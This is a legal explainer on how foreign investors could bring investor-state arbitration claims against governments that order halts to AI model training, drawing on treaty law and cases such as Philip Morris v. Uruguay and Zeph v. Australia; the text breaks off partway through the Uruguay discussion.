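# Investor-state arbitration claims against government-ordered technology halts, from nuclear power to AI training

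## How an investment treaty lets a foreign company claim money from a state

In investor-state arbitration, also called investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS), a foreign investor brings a claim directly against a state before an international tribunal. The right to claim usually comes from an investment treaty, in which states promise to protect each other's investors. The state that receives the investment is the host state, and the state whose nationality the investor holds is the home state. Companies have used the procedure against Germany's nuclear phase-out, Uruguay's rules on cigarette packs, Ontario's moratorium on offshore wind and Sweden's exclusion of the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network. A government that ordered companies to stop training the most powerful AI models could face the same kind of claim if foreign investors owned what the order shut down.

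### Why states sign, and how they consent in advance

Without a treaty, an investor in a dispute with a host government can sue in that government's courts or lobby its home state to take up the complaint. The home state's decision may depend on considerations unrelated to who is right, such as its relations with the host and the relative power of the two countries. An investment treaty gives the investor its own claim against the host state. States agree to this because they want foreign capital. The World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which administers many of these cases, describes foreign investment as a source of financing, technology and expertise, and presents impartial dispute settlement as a way to encourage it.

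By the end of 2025 states had concluded 3,369 such agreements, of which at least 2,661 were in force, according to *World Investment Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. Most are bilateral treaties, and the rest are broader economic agreements with investment provisions. Of the treaties now in force, 85 percent date from 2010 or earlier, when drafters tended to write broad promises with few exceptions. Three quarters of the treaties signed since 2021 contain an exception for good-faith measures in the public interest, and some protect investors without letting them sue. But about 96 percent of known claims have relied on treaties signed before 2010. A government assessing its exposure to claims over a training halt should therefore start with its treaties from the 1990s, since treaties from that decade account for about two thirds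 of known claims.

A tribunal can hear a case only if both sides have consented. In commercial arbitration, the parties consent in a contract with each other. Under an investment treaty, the host state consents in advance to arbitrate with every investor who qualifies, including companies that did not exist when it signed the treaty. The investor consents later, typically by filing the claim. States can also consent in a contract or a domestic investment law, but treaties are the most common source of consent. HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026 key trends and insights* (2026) shows that 62 percent of ICSID cases registered in the year to June 2026 were brought under a bilateral treaty and another 24 percent under some other treaty.

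### A claim from notice to award

If a government orders a foreign company to stop training models at a data centre it owns in that country, the company would normally begin with a notice of dispute, a letter that sets out its complaint. Many treaties then require a cooling-off period for negotiation. Some disputes go no further. Uber sent Colombia a notice in December 2019 over measures against its ride-hailing business, and a few months later a Colombian appeals court revoked the order against the company. Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi note in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (2026) that Uber has not registered a claim since.

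If talks fail, the company files a request for arbitration, which outlines the facts and the legal issues. ICSID registers the request unless the dispute is manifestly outside its jurisdiction. Registration takes three weeks or less on average, according to ICSID's *Overview of an Arbitration*. The parties then choose the tribunal, usually three arbitrators. The company appoints one, the state appoints another, and the two sides agree on the president. If one side refuses to appoint an arbitrator, or they cannot agree on a president, ICSID can fill the seat. It keeps a list of candidates, but the parties may choose people who are not on it.

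These three people, usually international lawyers, would have to judge whether a government had good reason to fear an AI model. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law*, McLaughlin (2023) argued that investment treaties are an unpredictable setting for disputes over AI rules, and that tribunals should make more use of expert witnesses and of written submissions from outsiders to the case.

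The parties exchange written arguments and then appear at hearings. The tribunal first decides whether it has jurisdiction, which depends on whether the claimant counts as a foreign investor under the treaty and has an investment in the host state's territory. It then decides the merits, meaning whether the state broke a promise in the treaty, and finally damages, meaning how much the state owes. A state may also object that a claim is inadmissible. In that case it usually accepts the tribunal's authority but argues that the claim should not go ahead in its present form or at this time, for instance because the investor skipped the cooling-off period. The line between the two kinds of objection is blurry, but it matters because a serious error about jurisdiction can lead to the annulment of the award, while an error about admissibility normally cannot do so on its own, according to the arbitration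 firm Aceris Law.

The tribunal's final, binding decision is called the award. By UNCTAD's count, states have won 38 percent of concluded cases and investors have won money in 29 percent. The parties settled 17 percent, mostly on confidential terms. Another 13 percent were discontinued, and in 3 percent the tribunal found a breach but awarded nothing. Counting settlements, the share of investors who received some payment must be higher than 29 percent.

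### ICSID and the alternatives

Treaties usually let the investor choose among sets of arbitration rules. The main choice is between arbitration under the ICSID Convention, a treaty in force since 1966, and under other rules, often those of the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). The proceedings are similar, as Steptoe's *Overview of procedure in ICSID arbitration* explains, but what happens after the award differs.

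No national court can set aside an ICSID award. The losing side can ask a separate committee to annul it, but only on five grounds: the tribunal was improperly constituted, it manifestly exceeded its powers, one of its members was corrupt, it seriously departed from a fundamental rule of procedure, or it failed to give reasons. A plain mistake about the law or the evidence is not a ground for annulment. ICSID reported that, up to the end of 2023, committees had annulled 5 percent of all awards under the Convention. A state that lost a case over a training halt because the arbitrators misread the science would most likely be unable to overturn the award.

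Arbitrations outside the ICSID system have a legal seat in some country, and the courts there can set the award aside. To collect elsewhere, the winner generally relies on the New York Convention, a treaty with more than 170 member states, which allows a court to refuse an award that conflicts with its own country's public policy. Courts cannot refuse ICSID awards on that ground. *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, gives this as a reason investors like the ICSID system. A company suing over a safety measure would have particular reason to prefer ICSID, since some courts might well regard a halt on dangerous training as a matter of public policy.

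### What the host state promises, and what it pays

Virtually all investment treaties forbid expropriation without compensation. In a direct expropriation, the state takes title to a property or seizes it. An indirect expropriation leaves the owner with title but destroys most of the investment's value or use. A claim over a training halt would be for indirect expropriation, because the company would still own its chips and buildings but would argue that it could no longer use them for their intended purpose.

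Fair and equitable treatment is a standard that protects investors against arbitrary, discriminatory or procedurally unfair conduct by a state. Many tribunals hold that it also protects an investor's legitimate expectations, meaning those that the state created by its assurances and the investor reasonably relied on. Almost 95 percent of treaties contain some version of the standard, according to Lightfoot and colleagues. Some treaties limit it to the minimum standard of treatment that customary international law already requires, which is harder for an investor to invoke.

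National treatment obliges the host state to treat foreign investors no less favourably than its own investors in like circumstances. A rule can breach this obligation without mentioning nationality. If a government set its computing threshold so that the halt caught every foreign developer and spared the local one, the foreign developers would have an obvious argument, although they would still have to show that they and the local developer were in like circumstances. Most-favoured-nation treatment makes the same comparison with investors from third countries. UNCTAD warns that tribunals may read a broad most-favoured-nation clause as letting an investor import a more generous promise from one of the host state's older treaties with another country. This can make careful wording in a new treaty less effective than its drafters hoped.

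The usual remedy for a breach is money. Quinn Emanuel tells its clients that a tribunal would ordinarily award compensation and would not order the state to issue a permit or repeal a law. General international law does recognise other remedies, including restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before the breach, and a tribunal could in theory order it where the treaty does not rule it out. But Álvarez-Zarate, Żenkiewicz and Turnbull observe that even references to remedies other than compensation are rare in investor-state cases. So a tribunal would not normally order a government to lift a training halt. The halt would stay in force during the case and could remain after the state had lost. Similarly, Germany kept to its nuclear phase-out and paid the Swedish utility Vattenfall to settle.

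### What a training halt would stop

In this report, a training halt is a government order to stop or not begin training AI models above a stated threshold of computing power or capability. A government might issue one on its own or to carry out an international agreement. Under such an agreement, the halt takes effect after a trigger finding, which is an official finding that an AI capability has reached an agreed level. The investor's first step is presumably the same in both cases, because the host state's own order stops the work. The state would raise the agreement later, as part of its defence.

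Several of the measures that lawyers expect governments to take against AI companies would form part of such a halt. *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations* (Eftekhar, 2026) lists limits on AI training and training data, the suspension of platforms, the revocation of licences and the closure of data centres. It discusses closures as a response to environmental harm, which is also the concern of many of the governments that have already acted. Ireland's energy regulator blocked new data-centre connections to the grid around Dublin from 2021 until December 2025, and Singapore stopped new data centres in 2019 and began to relax the rule in 2022. Those measures held up the construction of new data centres, whereas a training halt would affect facilities that were already running.

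Companies invest large sums in such facilities, much of it across borders. Microsoft has committed 15.2 billion dollars to AI infrastructure in the United Arab Emirates, and Google 15 billion to a site in Visakhapatnam, India. According to Quinn Emanuel, such sums buy land, buildings, substations, cooling systems, fibre connections and specialised chips, as well as less visible assets such as permits, power contracts and rights to a grid connection. Much of the equipment has few other uses once installed. Lenders and bondholders also have stakes in these projects, which some treaties cover.

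How much of this would sit idle depends on the wording of the order. Operators can also use training chips to run finished models for paying customers. An order that only stopped training above a threshold would still allow that business, so a site that mostly serves customers might lose little. An order to close the site, or a halt to training at a cluster built for a single very large run, would cost the owner far more.

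### Predictions of AI claims, and whether anyone has filed one

Several lawyers in 2026 expected claims over AI rules. Lightfoot and colleagues, in a paper published by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law and the law firm Cooley, predicted that technology companies would bring more treaty claims as governments regulated them more closely. Eftekhar, a legal adviser at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, called AI disputes "a very likely, if not an already existing, scenario". Quinn Emanuel wrote that the risk of a host state changing the rules after investors had committed capital was "no longer remote". White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* advised foreign AI companies to consider what protection investment treaties offer them.

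Law firms sell advice on these claims, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm. Two of the joint paper's three authors work at Cooley, and Quinn Emanuel's alert ends by listing steps for investors to take before a dispute arises. Few past cases support the forecast, either. Lightfoot and colleagues concede that technology companies have brought relatively few treaty claims, that most of these did not concern new regulation, and that suing the government of an important market is often unattractive.

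The law firms' remarks in favour of states deserve more weight because they go against the firms' commercial interest. Lightfoot and colleagues accept that a state could restrict or prohibit AI that threatened national security or its citizens' lives, even if the risks were still untested. Quinn Emanuel distinguishes a non-discriminatory pause, backed by evidence and due process, from a targeted reversal of permits or an indefinite limbo. A well-designed training halt would be in the first, safer category, at least in the view of lawyers who usually advise investors.

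There is no sign, as of mid-2026, that anyone has filed a claim over a restriction on AI. Eftekhar names none, although he describes such claims as "already existing", and White & Case write of such a dispute as something in the future. The closest filed case they discuss is Huawei's claim against Sweden, which began in 2022 and is still pending. The Chinese company Wingtech has only given notice of a dispute over the Dutch government's intervention in its chipmaker Nexperia, and Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, has only threatened to claim over a Canadian order to cease all operations in the country. An AI case could still exist without being publicly known, because parties can keep some arbitrations fully confidential. UNCTAD's *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026) counts 1,463 known treaty cases by the end of 2025, and UNCTAD revises its totals upward as old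 cases come to light.

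## Which AI developers and shareholders could bring a claim

Before a tribunal considers whether a training halt was justified, the claimant must show that it is entitled to bring a claim. It must be a national of another state that has a treaty in force with the state that ordered the halt, and the treaty must let investors go to arbitration. The claimant must also own an investment of a kind the treaty covers, in the territory of the state that ordered the halt. Australia defeated two well-known claims at this stage, one over cigarette packs and one over an iron ore project, so neither tribunal decided whether the Australian law at issue broke the treaty.

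### A developer against its own government

Investment treaties protect only foreign investors, so if the United States orders an American developer to stop training in Texas, the developer has no treaty to invoke. The ICSID Convention also bars claims by individuals who hold the host state's nationality, and it allows claims by a company incorporated there only if foreigners control the company and the state has agreed to treat it as foreign.

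This rule excludes many of the companies that a halt would hit hardest. Lightfoot and colleagues point out that technology companies often train their AI models from a central headquarters or a few server sites and sell the resulting services worldwide. Much of the loss from a halt would therefore fall on companies whose own government had ordered it.

Those companies would have to rely on domestic property law. In the United States they could sue under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Where a regulation limits the use of property without seizing it, courts usually weigh the economic loss, the owner's investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action, a test the Supreme Court set out in Penn Central v. New York City (1978). Owners of chips may be in a weaker position than owners of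 land. In Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992) the court remarked that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, although it was referring to goods whose only productive use is manufacture or sale. In most of Europe a company can take its own state to the European Court of Human Rights after exhausting the national courts, but that court gives governments wide latitude to regulate property.

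### Which of an AI company's assets count as investments

Most treaties define an investment with a long, open list of assets. Germany's model treaty of 2008 covers "every kind of asset". The 2008 treaty between the United States and Rwanda lists companies, shares, loans, intellectual property, permits and other property, and requires the asset to have the characteristics of an investment, such as a commitment of capital, an expectation of profit or the assumption of risk. A few agreements, including Canada's with Peru and Mexico's with China, use closed lists, which protect only the assets listed.

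An investor that goes to ICSID usually faces a further test, the Salini criteria, named after Salini v. Morocco. An investment should involve a contribution of money or other assets, a long duration, some risk, and a contribution to the host state's economy. Outside ICSID, a tribunal should in principle need to apply only the treaty's own definition, but Lightfoot and colleagues observe that tribunals there still tend to look for a contribution of assets, duration and risk.

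A data centre easily qualifies as an investment because its owner has committed a large sum, hopes to earn it back over many years, and bears the risk that demand will fall. Chips that the owner has installed there are part of the same investment. A developer that rents chips by the hour from a cloud provider is less likely to qualify, because it holds only a contract, may have committed no capital, and can leave at short notice. A lease of a whole cluster for several years would be much closer to ownership.

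Almost every investment treaty lists shares as a protected investment. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are less clearly covered. A treaty that covers intellectual property might protect them as trade secrets, and Lightfoot and colleagues think that broad definitions could include software and source code, though no tribunal has tested the point. But a company keeps its existing weights during a training halt and can still run or license the models. It loses the next model, which is not yet an asset that anyone owns. That loss would matter when the tribunal valued the data centre, but the future model would probably not count as a separate investment.

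Many legal systems do not recognise data as property. European law, for instance, gives people rights over their personal data and does not treat the data as belonging to the company that collected it. A claimant could present a training set as a protected database, as know-how, as a bundle of contractual rights, or under many treaties' catch-all for intangible property. No published award has settled whether any of these arguments would succeed, and a halt would not normally take the data away from the company.

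User subscriptions look like the weakest basis for a claim. Each one is a short contract for a service, and a monthly payment from a user in Seoul is hard to distinguish from ordinary commerce. A developer with only customers in the host country would therefore struggle. However, tribunals often consider an operation as a whole and protect it even if no single part would qualify alone, so a developer with a local data centre, staff and long service contracts could count its customers as part of the business that the halt damaged.

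### Traders and investors

It would also struggle to show that it had invested in the host state's territory. In Bayview Irrigation District v. Mexico, Texan irrigation districts complained that Mexico had withheld river water they depended on. The tribunal held that NAFTA, the North American trade agreement then in force, did not protect investors whose investments lay wholly in their own state, even if another member's measures affected them. In Apotex v. United States, a Canadian maker of generic drugs had done preparatory work in Canada to meet American rules for selling its products. The tribunal did not regard that work as an investment in the United States, because making drugs in Canada and exporting them was trade.

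A developer that trains in California and sells access to its models in another country is in much the same position as Apotex. If that country banned the service, the developer would lose a market, and investment treaties do not protect exporters' markets. The Bayview ruling would matter more when one state's measures in support of a halt affect investments in another country. If a government stopped exporting advanced chips to comply with a halt agreement, and a cluster abroad stood half-empty as a result, the cluster's owner would lose money, but its investment would not be in the territory of the state that caused the loss.

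Some tribunals have been more generous. In SGS v. Philippines, a liaison office with a few employees was enough of a connection, although the company did most of its work elsewhere. The tribunal in LESI v. Algeria accepted that a contractor could commit part of its investment from home, as long as it went into the project abroad. In Société Générale v. Dominican Republic, the tribunal counted a French bank's loans to Dominican borrowers as investments there, even though the money came from France. Lightfoot and colleagues infer that substantial operations or economic impact in the host state would probably be enough. Economic impact seems too low a bar, because every successful exporter has an economic impact on the countries it sells to, and Apotex still lost. In the other three cases, the investor had something more specific in the host state, such as staff, a project or local borrowers.

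Most claims over a training halt should meet the territorial test with little trouble, since the halt applies to computers inside the state that orders it. Claims by remote customers are more doubtful. A Korean developer, for example, might train on rented chips in an American data centre and have no other presence in the country. An American halt would stop its work, but the developer buys a service from the United States much as Apotex sold a product there. Unless it had paid for a cluster over several years, a tribunal might well consider it a trader rather than an investor.

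### Shareholders who claim on their own account

Shareholders can sometimes bring a claim when the company cannot or does not want to, as in the dispute over Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer. Coupang Inc., an American company whose shares trade in New York, owns the Korean subsidiary, Coupang Corp. After Coupang disclosed a data breach in November 2025, several Korean agencies opened investigations, and the head of the competition authority spoke of suspending the business.

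On January 22, 2026, two American investment firms, Greenoaks and Altimeter, gave notice that they would bring claims under the free trade agreement between the United States and South Korea (KORUS). Their *Notice of Intent to Bring Arbitration Claims Against the Republic of Korea* (2026) values their shares at more than 1.5 billion dollars. In the notice, the claimants are Greenoaks's two founders, Neil Mehta and Benjamin Peretz, both US nationals. They allege breaches of national treatment, most-favoured-nation treatment, fair and equitable treatment and the rule against expropriation. They estimate their own losses at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and those of all American investors at tens of billions.

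These investors own shares in Coupang, an American company, and hold any South Korean assets through it, so their case depends on treaty wording that covers indirectly owned assets. They do not need Coupang's cooperation to bring it. Mehta sits on Coupang's board but says he brought the case independently of the company, according to Axios' *U.S. investors sue South Korea over Coupang "discrimination"* (2026).

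Three more investment firms sent notices in February, bringing the total to five, the Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) reported. The investors could file claims 90 days after sending their notices, but it is unclear whether any of them has. South Korea denies that it discriminated, and in July its foreign ministry rejected a US congressional report that accused it of doing so (Kim, 2026, *South Korea disputes US congressional report claiming discrimination against Seattle-based Coupang*). On November 5 a Seoul court rejected Coupang's own suit against a fine of about 423 billion won (315 million dollars), according to The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026).

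The investors must also show that the loss is theirs. Under KORUS an investor may claim for its own loss, or on behalf of a company it owns or controls in the host state. An investor with a small stake can claim only for its own loss. Tribunals have often let shareholders recover for a fall in the value of their shares, but the United States has argued in other cases that a loss to the company is not a loss to the shareholder. It would presumably argue the same if foreign shareholders brought a claim against it over a training halt.

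### Four cases, and the treaties that decide them

Whether any of these investors can go to arbitration depends on their home country and the country that ordered the halt. Treaty coverage is patchy, and some of the largest gaps are between close allies.

| Investor from | Halt ordered by | Treaty | Arbitration for investors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | South Korea | KORUS, in force since 2012 | Yes |
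| United States | Singapore | Free trade agreement, in force since 2004 | Yes |
| United States | Australia | Free trade agreement, in force since 2005 | No general right |
| United States | Britain, Germany, France, Japan, India or the United Arab Emirates | No bilateral investment treaty | No |
| South Korea or Singapore | United States | The same agreements as above | Yes |
| China | Germany, the Netherlands or Sweden | Bilateral treaties | Yes |
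| China | Britain | Bilateral treaty of 1986 | Only on the amount of compensation for expropriation |
| China | United States | No bilateral investment treaty | No |

If South Korea ordered a halt, an American developer that owns a data centre near Seoul would pass every test and could file a claim after giving notice and waiting. Quinn Emanuel points out that in large projects, different entities may own the land, the computing equipment and the intellectual property. The claimant should be the company that owns, directly or indirectly, whatever the halt has left idle. KORUS would also protect the developer less than many older treaties would, because its guarantee of fair and equitable treatment goes no further than the customary minimum standard.

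If the same developer had built in the United Arab Emirates, it could not rely on an American treaty. The United States has no investment treaty with the Emirates, where Microsoft has invested, or with India, where Google has. The developer might still find the host state's consent to arbitrate in a contract or a domestic investment law. If it invested through a subsidiary in a third country that has a treaty with the host state, the subsidiary could claim. A foreign lender might also claim under its home state's treaty, though Quinn Emanuel warns that some treaties exclude short-term commercial debt and that a lender is not protected merely because the borrower's project is.

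If the United States orders the halt and a Korean or Singaporean fund owns shares in an American developer, the developer cannot claim, but the fund can try. Territory is a simpler issue for the fund than for Coupang's investors, because the company it has invested in is in the host state. Its main difficulty would be the argument over whether the loss is its own or the developer's. A Singaporean parent company that owned the whole developer could claim for the whole loss, whereas a fund with one percent could hope to recover at most one percent of it. A German, Japanese or Emirati shareholder would have no treaty to use, even with a far larger stake. The amount the United States might owe therefore depends less on how much foreigners have invested in its AI companies than on which countries they come from.

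A Chinese investor in Europe would often be well placed to bring a claim. The treaty that China and Germany signed in 2003 lets investors arbitrate disputes about their investments generally, so a Chinese owner of a data centre near Frankfurt could use it. Chinese companies are already turning to arbitration in Europe, as Huawei's claim against Sweden and Wingtech's notice to the Netherlands show. In Britain the same owner could arbitrate much less, because Britain's treaty with China, like many that China signed in the 1980s, only allows arbitration over how much a state must pay for an expropriation. The EU and China concluded an investment agreement in principle in 2020, but it never entered into force, and its text gave investors no right to arbitrate.

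### Restructuring to gain a treaty

An investor not covered by a treaty with the host state may try to gain coverage by placing a holding company in a country that has one. Quinn Emanuel advises that a genuine structure can qualify if the investor sets it up before a dispute is foreseeable, even if treaty protection influenced the choice of country. If the investor restructures later, the state can object that the restructuring is an abuse of process.

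Philip Morris restructured too late. Australia's government announced on April 29, 2010 that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes, as Dorsey & Whitney (2016) recount. In 2011 Philip Morris International rearranged its companies so that Philip Morris Asia, in Hong Kong, became the sole owner of the shares in the Australian subsidiaries. Parliament's Plain Packaging Act became law on November 21, 2011, and IISD's *Corporate restructuring and abuse of rights* notes that Philip Morris Asia served its notice of arbitration that same day, under the treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. In December 2015 the tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris Asia Limited -and- The Commonwealth of Australia*, it found that the principal, if not the sole, purpose of the restructuring was to gain the treaty's protection for a claim against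 the packaging law. (The group's separate claim against Uruguay did reach the merits.)

Philip Morris acted before the law was passed but after the government had announced it, which was too late. For an AI developer, the safe period probably also ends with the first concrete proposal. An announcement that the government would stop training above a stated threshold would very likely make a particular dispute foreseeable, whereas general talk of pausing AI, which has gone on for years, would hardly do so. A signed halt agreement might also be enough, even if nobody knew when the trigger finding would come, because every developer could see from the text what would follow.

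Zeph v. Australia failed for a different reason, and it is the closest thing to a test of whether a company can sue its own state through a foreign shell. Clive Palmer, an Australian businessman, controlled Mineralogy, a mining company in a long dispute with the state of Western Australia. During that dispute, in late 2018 and early 2019, Palmer's group inserted a New Zealand company and then a Singaporean one, Zeph, between him and Mineralogy. In 2020 Western Australia passed a law cancelling two arbitral awards in Mineralogy's favour. Zeph responded in 2023 by claiming about 300 billion Australian dollars under the free trade agreement between the ASEAN countries, Australia and New Zealand.

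The tribunal declined jurisdiction in September 2025. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Zeph Investments v. Australia* (2026) explains that the agreement protects an investor who makes an investment, and that the tribunal read this as requiring a commitment of resources, whether money, assets, know-how or labour. Zeph had acquired Mineralogy in exchange for about six million newly issued Zeph shares. Zeph then had nothing but one Singapore dollar of share capital, so the new shares were worthless and it had contributed nothing. Zeph also argued that it had managed Mineralogy and left profits in the business, but the tribunal found too little evidence of distinct management services and held that the profits belonged to Mineralogy.

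Zeph then went to the Swiss courts, because the arbitration had its seat in Geneva. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the award on June 15, 2026, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *Zeph Investments Pte Ltd v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2026). Clyde & Co's *Zeph v Australia* (2026) reports that the court reviewed the tribunal's reading of the treaty but generally accepted its findings of fact. When the tribunal ruled, Rowland, Australia's attorney-general, announced that Zeph must pay Australia's costs of 13.6 million Australian dollars. Palmer still has three other claims open, together worth 120 billion dollars, according to *Despite losing Swiss court decision, Clive Palmer could still sue Australia* by AFTINET, a group that campaigns against investor-state arbitration.

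An American developer that placed itself under a Singaporean shell company in order to sue the United States could expect the same objection. But the reasoning depends on the treaty's wording and the facts. In Vannessa Ventures v. Venezuela, which Kluwer Arbitration Blog cites for contrast, a majority of the tribunal accepted, very reluctantly, that a purchase price of 50 dollars was enough under a different treaty. A holding company that had raised its own money and paid for a data centre would have a much better case than Zeph. Because the Zeph tribunal ended its analysis at the missing contribution, it did not decide whether the restructuring was also an abuse of process.

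States can protect themselves further with a denial-of-benefits clause. The clause usually lets a host state refuse protection to a company that has no substantial business in its supposed home state, if people from the host state or a third country own or control it. Australia relied on one against Zeph as well, arguing that the company had no substantive business in Singapore, but the tribunal did not need to rule on it. In Pacific Rim v. El Salvador, El Salvador successfully used such a clause against a mining company that had moved its registration from the Cayman Islands to the United States.

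Many older treaties lack these clauses, and some tribunals have refused to let a state invoke one after the investor has filed its claim. A government preparing a halt would therefore do well to check beforehand whether shell companies own any of its data centres. The clause also would not apply to a developer's regional headquarters in Singapore with several hundred staff, because that is a substantial business.

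### The state that would have to answer the claim

The investor would bring its claim against the state that carried out the halt, even if an international body had made the trigger finding. That body would not be a party to the investment treaty and would not have agreed to arbitrate. A national government is also responsible for the actions of its regional and local authorities. In the Zeph case, Western Australia passed the law, but the claim was against the Commonwealth of Australia. So if California halted training at a Korean company's data centre, the company would bring its claim against the United States.

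## When a ban counts as expropriation

Investment treaties typically let a state expropriate foreign property if it acts for a public purpose, without discrimination and with due process, and pays compensation. So if a training halt amounted to expropriation, the government would owe compensation, however good its reasons were. Its best defence is that it regulated the investment without expropriating it.

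### The test for indirect expropriation

A tribunal first has to identify the investment, and this choice can decide the case. A cluster barred from training models has lost most of its purpose, but the developer's whole business in the country, including its sales of finished models, may be much less affected. Some tribunals have looked at a single asset and others at the entire business.

The tribunal then measures the loss, which usually must amount to substantial deprivation. Tribunals have never set a fixed percentage for this. The tribunal in LG&E v. Argentina, a dispute over gas tariffs, held that lower profits are not enough if the business carries on.

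The loss must also last. In S.D. Myers v. Canada, the government closed the border for about sixteen months to exports of PCBs, a toxic waste that an American company had planned to treat in Ohio. The tribunal found no expropriation because the closure had only delayed the company's opportunity, although Canada lost on other grounds. In Wena Hotels v. Egypt, a state-owned company seized two hotels from their British operator and held them for nearly a year, and the tribunal found this long enough. A pause in AI training looks more like the border closure, since nobody else takes over the data centre.

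Even if the loss is large and lasting, the state can invoke its police powers. It must show that it acted in good faith to protect public welfare and did not discriminate. Many tribunals also require the measure to be proportionate to its aim. If the state succeeds, it owes nothing for expropriation, though it may still have breached another promise in the treaty.

### Whether the state's reasons matter

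Some tribunals have looked only at the effect on the investor. In Metalclad v. Mexico (2000), an American company had built a hazardous-waste landfill with federal approval. The municipality refused it a permit, and the state governor later declared the area a reserve for rare cacti. The tribunal found an expropriation and saw no need to consider the governor's motives. In Santa Elena v. Costa Rica (2000), the tribunal held that an environmental purpose did not change the duty to pay compensation. Investors still cite Santa Elena, but it is weak authority on regulation because Costa Rica accepted that it had taken the land, and the two sides were arguing about the price.

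The argument for judging a ban only by its effect concerns who should bear the cost of a public benefit. Born's *Concurring and Dissenting Opinion* (2016) in the Philip Morris case quotes the tribunal in Quasar de Valores v. Russia, which saw some force in the view that a state should not place so high a burden on one foreign investor without paying, even when it regulates in good faith. An AI developer with an idle cluster would similarly argue that its shareholders should not have to pay for a shutdown that makes everyone safer.

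Other tribunals hold that genuine regulation is not expropriation, however much the investor loses. In Saluka v. Czech Republic (2006), the central bank had put a failing bank into forced administration, and a foreign shareholder lost its entire investment. The tribunal found no expropriation, because a state need not compensate investors for good-faith, non-discriminatory regulation in the normal exercise of its powers, though the Czech Republic had treated the shareholder unfairly in other ways. States could hardly govern if they had to pay whenever a rule hurt an investor. The risk of this approach is that a government can find a public purpose for almost any measure.

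Tecmed v. Mexico (2003) falls between these positions. Mexico had refused to renew a Spanish company's permit for a landfill after local protests. The tribunal accepted that police powers exist but asked whether the burden on the company was proportionate to the public interest. It found an expropriation because the company had lost everything, its violations were minor, and the site posed no serious threat to health. A government that ordered a halt would find this test harder to meet than the one in Saluka, because it would have to show that the danger was grave enough to justify the loss. It would probably also have to explain why licensing or inspections would not have been enough.

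Many recent treaties specify when regulation counts as indirect expropriation. The American model treaties of 2004 and 2012 provide that non-discriminatory rules to protect health, safety or the environment are not indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances". The EU's agreement with Canada also protects such rules, unless their impact is so severe in light of their purpose that they appear manifestly excessive. KORUS, the agreement that an American developer near Seoul would use, has a similar clause. Most treaties from the 1990s have no such clause, so a claim under one of them would depend much more on the views of the three arbitrators.

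### Philip Morris v. Uruguay

The best-known decision on police powers came under one of these older treaties. Philip Morris International is an American company, and the United States has an investment treaty with Uruguay that allows for public health rules, but the group claimed through two Swiss companies and their Uruguayan subsidiary, Abal, under Switzerland's 1988 treaty with Uruguay. Its lawyers stressed that the Swiss treaty's article on expropriation had no health exception.

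Philip Morris and its Uruguayan subsidiary, Abal, objected to two rules. In August 2008 the health ministry allowed only one version of each cigarette brand. Uruguay had already banned words such as "light" and "mild", but officials believed smokers still thought some versions, recognisable by their colours, were safer. According to ICSID's *Award* (2016), Abal kept Marlboro Red and withdrew Marlboro Gold, Blue and Fresh Mint. Abal said it lost seven of its thirteen varieties in total. In June 2009 a presidential decree raised the health warnings from 50 to 80 percent of the front and back of each pack.

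Philip Morris filed its request for arbitration in February 2010. It asked the tribunal to order Uruguay to withdraw the rules or, failing that, to pay damages. It first claimed at least 25.7 million dollars and later reduced this to 22.3 million plus interest.

Philip Morris argued that each variety was an investment in its own right and that Uruguay had destroyed seven of them. Uruguay replied that seizing one of an investor's thirteen buildings would be expropriation, but that if a state banned the use of seven because they contained asbestos, a tribunal should consider the effect on the whole portfolio. The tribunal agreed to assess Abal's business as a whole, because the rule had affected all of it and Abal had changed prices across its range in response. Philip Morris conceded that Abal had grown more profitable since 2011 and argued only that it would otherwise have earned even more,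 which fell far short of substantial deprivation.

The tribunal also held that a trademark gives its owner the right to stop others from using it, but not an absolute right to use it free of regulation. Abal could still sue anyone who copied Marlboro Gold.

The arbitrators could have stopped there, but they also held that Uruguay had validly exercised its police powers. The treaty did not mention these powers, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires tribunals to read a treaty in light of other rules of international law that bind the parties. The tribunal traced the principle from a 1903 ruling on measures during an epidemic to a consistent trend in awards after 2000. It also treated the clauses in recent American, Canadian and European texts as statements of existing general international law. If later tribunals accept that reasoning, states with old treaties have much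 the same protection as states with new ones. All three arbitrators rejected the expropriation claim.

### Fair treatment and the health bodies' evidence

Philip Morris also claimed a breach of fair and equitable treatment. The Swiss treaty does not limit this protection to the minimum standard in customary international law, and the tribunal declined to read that limit into it. The tribunal then considered whether the rules were arbitrary. A 1989 judgment of the International Court of Justice defines arbitrariness as a wilful disregard of due process that shocks, or at least surprises, a sense of juridical propriety.

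The single-presentation rule was harder to defend. No other country had adopted it, and the tribunal conceded that the records of the meetings behind it were scant. The majority described it as a "bright idea" for correcting the false belief that some cigarettes were safer than others. It held that the government had a wide margin of appreciation, a term from European human rights law for the latitude that judges leave to national authorities. As evidence that the rule had reduced smoking, Uruguay pointed to a fall in the share of adults who smoked, from about 32 to 25 percent. Philip Morris said that sales had fallen about as much as already forecast. The majority did not decide whether the rule had reduced smoking, because it judged the rule by what was reasonable when Uruguay adopted it.

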